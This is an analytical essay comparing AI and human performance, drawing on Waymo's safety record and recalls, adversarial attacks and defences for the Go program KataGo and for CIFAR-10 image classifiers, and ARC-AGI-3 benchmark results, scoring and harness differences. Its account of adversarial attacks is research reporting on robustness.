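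That ratio could also be low because automated cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. If this were the whole explanation, automated cars would be hit from behind more often per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues estimate that they are hit from behind 40% less often, although the interval just includes no difference.

### Matching the human baseline

Federal rules required operators of automated cars to report even very minor contacts during the years Teoh and colleagues studied, while the figures for human drivers come from police reports. According to a federal estimate that Waymo cites, people don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property or 32% of those that cause injury. Comparing the raw totals would therefore be biased against the automated cars.

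Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the operators' descriptions of 736 incidents and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They counted the 22% of incidents for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". This method relies on judgement, but at the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. To remove that difference, Teoh and colleagues would have had to wrongly exclude 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor.

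They also removed motorways from the human data, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. They couldn't match speed limits too, because nobody publishes human mileage for each limit. Roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes but 8% of people's, so some of the difference may come from Waymo's cars driving more on slower roads.

Waymo's own method matches locations more closely. It weights the human crash rate by how much Waymo's cars drive in each part of a city, because denser areas tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

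These choices have a large effect on the baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's figure corrects for unreported crashes and reflects the busy areas where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. The two sources also count Waymo's injury crashes differently. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction, and the IIHS method gives about 76%. Both sources show an advantage for Waymo, but its size depends heavily on the baseline.

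Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. In about half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Jang compared the shares of automated and human-driven crashes that caused an injury and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. But empty cars can't explain the lower number of crashes, or Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

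The human baseline also includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo has a model of an attentive driver for use in simulations, but no one knows how many miles such drivers cover on real roads. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles accounts for the age of the car by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The comparison doesn't account for whether the human drivers were drunk, tired or distracted.

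Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would also have none about one time in three. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. If the cars were twice as safe, they would have about three, but a fleet no safer than people would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a difference.

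### School buses, floods and power cuts

Several incidents show Waymo's cars handling less common situations badly. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that all the affected cars had already received an update. But fixing one version of a situation evidently doesn't always fix the next. Palyekar reported for Reuters that Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus in Texas in January 2026, and that the National Transportation Safety Board was investigating.

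In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, then drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles as a result, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), and temporarily suspended its service in the city, according to Transport Topics (2026). As an interim measure, the company changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood (NHTSA, 2026). This reduces the danger by limiting the conditions in which the cars drive, but doesn't make them better at dealing with floods.

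Another recall, of up to 3,871 vehicles, followed in June 2026 because cars could drive at speed into construction zones on motorways (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software sometimes failed to recognize the zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The main crash comparisons don't cover motorways, so they provide little evidence about this problem.

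Other failures wouldn't appear in crash statistics. Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* The company also faces investigations over a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

People also drive into floods and past school buses, so these incidents don't show that the cars are worse than people in such situations. They do show a disadvantage of running a whole fleet on the same software. In a power cut, every car may stop, whereas human drivers would react in different ways. But one update can correct the whole fleet if the developer understands the fault.

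Waymo's cars also get help from people. When a situation is confusing, a car can send a remote worker a request for more information about its surroundings. An independent audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice and that the cars count as autonomous. Even so, the crash figures are for cars with human support, so they don't show how the cars would do without it.

Waymo's record also does not carry over to driverless cars in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track. It passed 6 of 14 tests of driving competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

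### Robust driving without generality

Waymo's record is evidence against the strongest reading of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The streets its cars drive on are never exactly like those in their training data, yet the cars crash less often than people do. By Waymo's figures, the reduction in injury crashes ranges across cities from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. So a machine that learns from past data can be more robust than the average person at a practical skill in a changing environment.

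Landgrebe and Smith could answer that driving needs only a partial model of the world, and they accept that partial models of complex systems exist. This answer would protect their claim about AGI, but then we couldn't predict from non-ergodicity alone which tasks machines will fail at. They would need another way to separate driving from the tasks they consider impossible.

The record doesn't establish generality, because the cars do one job in places their operator has chosen. The cities in Waymo's data get almost no snow, and the comparison covers only ordinary streets. A person who can drive can also help a passenger who faints or change a wheel. The cars' driving skill is no evidence that a machine could handle these other tasks equally well.

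Even within driving, crashes per mile measure average performance, so a situation that comes up once in ten million miles hardly affects the rate, however badly the cars handle it. A car that can't determine what to do can also usually slow down and stop, a fallback that many other tasks lack. Stopping can block traffic, as the gridlock in San Francisco shows, but it is still safer than continuing at speed.

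The comparison also provides little evidence about how AI and people would compare with equal resources. Waymo describes its system as having the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, including simulation, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. The comparison doesn't test robustness against an opponent either, because hardly anyone in ordinary traffic is trying to make the cars fail.

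## Go programs and image classifiers that fail against an opponent

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any person, yet it lost almost every game to an opponent that beginners can beat. A program that beats every human champion can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate attack, even in a board game, where the opponent is always trying to make it fail.

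### An adversary for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Developers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that 128 visits are enough for superhuman play.

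The adversary was a second program that trained by playing only against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. In 247 of 250 games, KataGo without search passed when doing so lost it the game. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86. After they stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost every game.

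They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. It also beat the original version, even when KataGo searched very deeply:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Deeper search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits at five positions from games it had lost with a million. Each position was its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

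The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo's play.

### The ring of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing a ring:

1. It places a small group in an area that KataGo dominates, where the group looks lost.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
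3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary started the small group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move. In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

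In the Go forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, who posts as lightvector, attributed the failures of several Go programs to the same faulty rule for judging whether a group is safe. RobertJasiek objected that nobody could know which rule a neural network had learned. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives Wu's view some support. They recoloured a single stone so that a ring was no longer complete. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

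People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the team hadn't set up. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

Beating KataGo with ordinary play is much harder. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second with an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that he also won the third. Shin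 therefore needed two extra stones to win by normal means, while a weaker player who knew KataGo's weakness could give it nine stones and still win.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with rings. The resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against each.

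In another defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the original type of network caused the weakness, this change should have removed it.

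| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
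| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. It then can't capture a stone in return, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal that marks such moves as illegal. The attack took only 6% of the computing power used to train its target.

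The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, a separately trained adversary almost always lost once KataGo had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. But none of the defended programs was as robust as a person. The successful rings differed in size, shape and contents, and people find all of them about equally easy to handle. The programs had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning what the rings had in common.

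Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Faster ways of finding attacks could therefore make this kind of training far more effective.

A later design mixes the two types of network. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested it in 720 games that began from ring positions (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025). The original adversary's success rate was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% against a conventional network of the same depth. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their program, and new adversaries defeated all three earlier defences. KataGo started using transformer networks in its main training run in August 2026. Its announcements describe them as stronger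 and more efficient but don't mention ring attacks.

### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a system give a wrong answer. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and horses. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high and has three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8:

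|δᵢ| ≤ 8 for every i from 1 to 3,072

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th number. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The classifier's answer for a photograph counts as correct only if it still gives the right category after the attack.

Small changes can have a large effect because a network adds up evidence from many pixels. Suppose a very simple classifier scales all the pixel values to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the most harmful direction changes the total by 0.96. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.02, because most of them cancel out.

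The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images to fool the network and teach it to classify them correctly anyway. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation. The method also reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared networks of the same design and found that robust ones scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

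Attacks and defences have alternated for image classifiers, as they have in Go. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether robustness guarantees make systems secure, describes how adversarial training stopped one-step attacks and researchers then developed attacks with several steps. Defensive distillation countered those until new attacks broke it too.

### Do robust classifiers need more resources?

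Three theoretical results connect robustness to limited resources. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied the task of deciding which of two overlapping clouds a point in d dimensions came from. With a suitable overlap, a learner can do this with 99% accuracy after one labelled example. If an opponent may shift every coordinate by a fixed amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to √d. A learner with few examples makes a small error in each coordinate. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary points, but an opponent can choose shifts that make them add up.

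A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this formula it would require about seven times as many examples. But the number of extra examples needed depends on the task and the learner. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a task in which every feature is either 1 or −1. A learner that rounds each altered feature to the nearer of these two values needs no extra data, so a suitable inductive bias can replace additional examples.

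The second result concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models that fit noisy training data very closely. They prove, for a broad class of models and data, that:

L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

L measures how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes slightly, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each, and p is the number of parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A model with 50,000 parameters might fit them, but its L would be at least about 55. Lowering this minimum to about 1 would take around 154 million parameters. The real requirement is probably lower, because the values in a photograph don't vary independently.

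*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck et al., 2019) constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate amount of data is enough to identify it. But any learner that relies on averages over the data, as many standard methods do, would need an infeasible amount of computation to find it. A non-robust classifier for the same task is easy to learn.

All three results would also apply to brains, and none sets a limit at the human level. The result about parameters may help explain why people are hard to fool. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, several hundred thousand times the number of parameters in a large CIFAR-10 classifier. If this partly explains human robustness, a bigger machine could have the same advantage. The third result, on intractability, concerns a task designed to be hard, and people's ability to recognize objects suggests that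 everyday vision isn't intractable in this way.

### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much robustness more resources would buy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted formulas to the results. With the best possible training images, their main formula is:

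loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from the data. Loss measures how badly the network does on both ordinary and attacked images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The team estimates that a network with unlimited parameters and perfect data would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked images.

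Guided by these formulas, they trained a network that got 73.71% of attacked images right, compared with a previous record of 71.07%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. The formulas predict that reaching the human level by the same methods would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time.

To see why accuracy should level off at 90%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their network had got wrong. GPT-4 classified them too. If the people had classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

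Many of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. The researchers judged an image valid if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others were too ambiguous to identify. The test still counts the original label as the correct answer for invalid images.

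Flaws in the test therefore largely explain this plateau. Where the label doesn't match what an image shows, even a perfect observer would lose points, and a machine that saw better than people could not show it. Without the 727 invalid images, the human average rises to 96.46% and the network's score to 79.49%. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points is a real disadvantage for the network.

The two 90% figures match less closely than they appear to. One is extrapolated far beyond any network yet trained, and the other comes from three people who knew the project. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the human figure doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed for them. If anything, this makes the comparison too favourable to people.

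*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public ranking. The network's score is far below 90%, so the predicted plateau can't explain why no one has beaten it. The cost of training may be a better explanation.

### Altered images that influence people

Adversarial examples can also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people choose the wrong category more often.

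Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, removed the time limit. They altered the same photograph in two ways and asked people, for example, which version looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect on people is much weaker than on ordinary networks, which often give a completely wrong answer with high confidence.

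Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that altered images fool people more easily if the target network has first had adversarial training to make it more robust. With some of these images, extra time doesn't help people. A likely reason is that a robust network relies more on the features people use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it. As networks become more robust, the attacks that still work on them should increasingly work on people too.

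### Frozen programs and people who learn

Nobody has tested people as severely as researchers have tested these machines. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor to look for weaknesses in copies of KataGo that couldn't learn from their losses. An attacker can't make a person play the same opponent millions of times and forget every game. If someone could, they might find strange weaknesses in people too, as optical illusions suggest. People's worst-case performance, and how far it exceeds that of machines, is therefore largely unknown.

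The ring attack is still a weakness that people don't have. A human player can use it to beat bots they have never played, without access to the program's network, and a beginner can learn to defend against it. KataGo's enormous lead in ordinary games did not reveal this weakness, so evidence that a machine is better on average can't establish that it is also better against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

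The same fact counts against explaining the failure by limited resources alone. A beginner with a few months of practice recognizes an endangered ring while looking ahead very little, but KataGo can miss it after examining a billion positions. A finite system can therefore recognize the danger, and KataGo lacks a suitable way of representing the ring. However, people needed far fewer games to acquire that representation, which supports the equal-resources version of the claim for present training methods.

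Part of the human advantage is that people keep learning after a defeat. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving machines the same ability by updating a program while attackers are still looking for its weaknesses. An attacker would then have to find a new trick each time, as people usually must against human opponents.

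## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

People learn to spot an endangered ring of stones after far fewer games than KataGo played. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of quick learning across many different games. People and AI systems play unfamiliar games without instructions, and an AI's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on nearly every level.

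### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019, alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the series and an annual competition.

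The foundation keeps the official test tasks secret so that nobody can memorize the answers, but this protection has weakened. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained the code. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. The model then has much less to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

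### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

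The designers assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Random play was not supposed to solve any level more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy first levels.

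Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so a high score on the public games is much weaker evidence of quick learning than a high score on the hidden ones.

### The human study

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for any skill. Each person came for 90 minutes and tried about nine games, with one attempt and up to 30 minutes for each. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

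About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it selected them, and doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, 145 of which (42%) succeeded. In one game, all ten players succeeded, but in another only 2 of 14 did.

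### Scoring by the number of actions

For each level that an AI completes, the score is:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. Official tests stop the AI at five times the human number, when the level would be worth 4%. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* sets the maximum at 115%, although the formula printed there would allow 132%.)

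Later levels count for more, since each level's weight is its number. The table shows an invented game with six levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (156% without the maximum) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 3.20 |
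| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
| **Total (weights: 21)** | | | | **11.10** |

The AI scores 11.10/21, or 53%, for this game. It couldn't have scored more than 15/21, or 71%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The AI's overall score is the average of its scores on all games.

The human baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck. In at least one game, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one made it impossible to achieve the minimum number of actions. Scores were also capped at 100% per level, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. In April 2026, the foundation changed the baseline to the median player's number of actions and raised the maximum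 score per level to 115%. It reported that scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

Even the new baseline is higher than a typical person's performance, because the median covers only the players who completed the level. Ten people played each of five public games, and the published results show how far each player got. Under the official rules, those players could have averaged at most 67%, however few actions they used. A score of 100% therefore reflects the combined results of successful players, and most individuals would score well below it.

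### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the tested models, at 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the official record rose to 7.8% in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for September, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize published its latest results on December 4, and Faisal (2026) reports similar differences for newer models in *ARC Prize 2026*.

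| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry notes from one turn to the next. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the version in use in July discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, like a person who forgets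 their thoughts after every move and has to reconstruct the plan from a notepad.

OpenAI objected to this arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its own harness kept the reasoning and compressed long histories instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The foundation now reports results for both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it.

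These features made more difference to Astra than the amount of reasoning did. It scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and reasoning set to the maximum. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

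The provider's harness is probably fairer for comparing AI with people, because people remember their thoughts between moves. Its memory features are also general and contain no advice about the games. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it too. Astra's lower score with the standard harness shows that its skill depends heavily on how its memory works. People would presumably also do worse without their memories, but nobody has tested this.

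Results from harnesses built for these particular games are harder to interpret, because part of the skill may come from the designer. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and use it to plan. It reached about 99% on the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

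The format of the game may also affect how well a model plays. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. The model failed to finish the level in 200 to 300 actions when it was given a grid of numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it was given a picture, and in 6 when it could also write code. A person needs about 10. Each format was tried only once, so the exact numbers mean little.

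The foundation had concluded that perception wasn't limiting the models, because a model using the Duke harness could succeed with the same input. But that harness lets the model process the grid with code, which may have compensated for a perception problem. If so, the very low March scores partly reflect how the models received the games, and understate how well they could learn.

### Fewer actions than people

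At its maximum reasoning setting and with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that could solve the games might need much more exploration. The foundation says this is still true of brute-force methods. But once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people.

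This is important evidence about the equal-resources version of the claim. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs with a new game, and learning from little experience is supposed to be a human strength. The result also counts against a plateau at the human level, at least for these games. The benchmark caps scores at 100%, but the action counts show that Astra went well past the median.

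Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it should lengthen the part with colour 8 and then shorten the part with colour 10. In a separate test where it could run code, it began the maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The copies of KataGo that lost to ring attacks couldn't revise their model of the game this way.

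The comparison favours Astra in some ways. The participants earned money for solving games but not for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think long before each move. Astra could think as much as its settings allowed without lowering its score. The action count also doesn't reflect what each side learned beforehand. People bring years of experience with objects and often with video games, but Astra learned from far more text and code than anyone could read. Its training may also have included similar games, although the differences between the public and hidden games reduce this advantage.

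### Dollars and energy per game

Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. The run with the standard harness cost $475 per game and scored much lower. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, before bonuses. At the 42% success rate from the public games, each game solved by a person would cost about $35. Astra was roughly ten times as expensive per solved game, though the true ratio may be smaller because its games were harder.

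Other systems are much cheaper. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that GPT-5.6 Sol used to score 85.1% on the public games for less than $20 per game.

Most of the money paid to the participants was for their time, so ARC Prize also estimates the energy their brains used. At 20 watts, a brain uses 30 watt-hours in a 90-minute session, or 3.3 per game. That much electricity would cost 0.067 cents. This isn't comparable with Astra's $342, because OpenAI's prices also have to cover chips, staff and other costs. If electricity made up 1% of the price, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, or 5,000 times as much as a brain. The real share could be several times higher or lower.

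The foundation's competition allows a better estimate because its rules limit the hardware. Entries must finish the whole test within nine hours on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. They have no internet access, so they can't use models such as GPT or Claude, and ARC Prize requires the winners to publish their code. In June, the leading entry came from a company called Tufa Labs and used a small open-source language model. Banwait gives its score as 1.21%. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with a final score of 72.56%.

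*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the card. The system tried short series of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out, without changing the model's parameters in response to the test games. Offline systems also improved on the older grid puzzles. The best one scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 (also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), compared with 24% a year earlier.

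Nine hours for 55 games is about ten minutes per game, the same as the participants' average. If the card draws 600 watts throughout, it uses about 98 watt-hours per game.

| Player | Result | Energy per game |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participant | solved 42% of attempts (public games) | 3.3 watt-hours (brain only) |
| Tufa Labs' offline entry | scored 72.56% (hidden games) | about 98 watt-hours (graphics card only) |
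| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | scored 99.9% (hidden games) | about 17,000 watt-hours, if electricity is 1% of the price |

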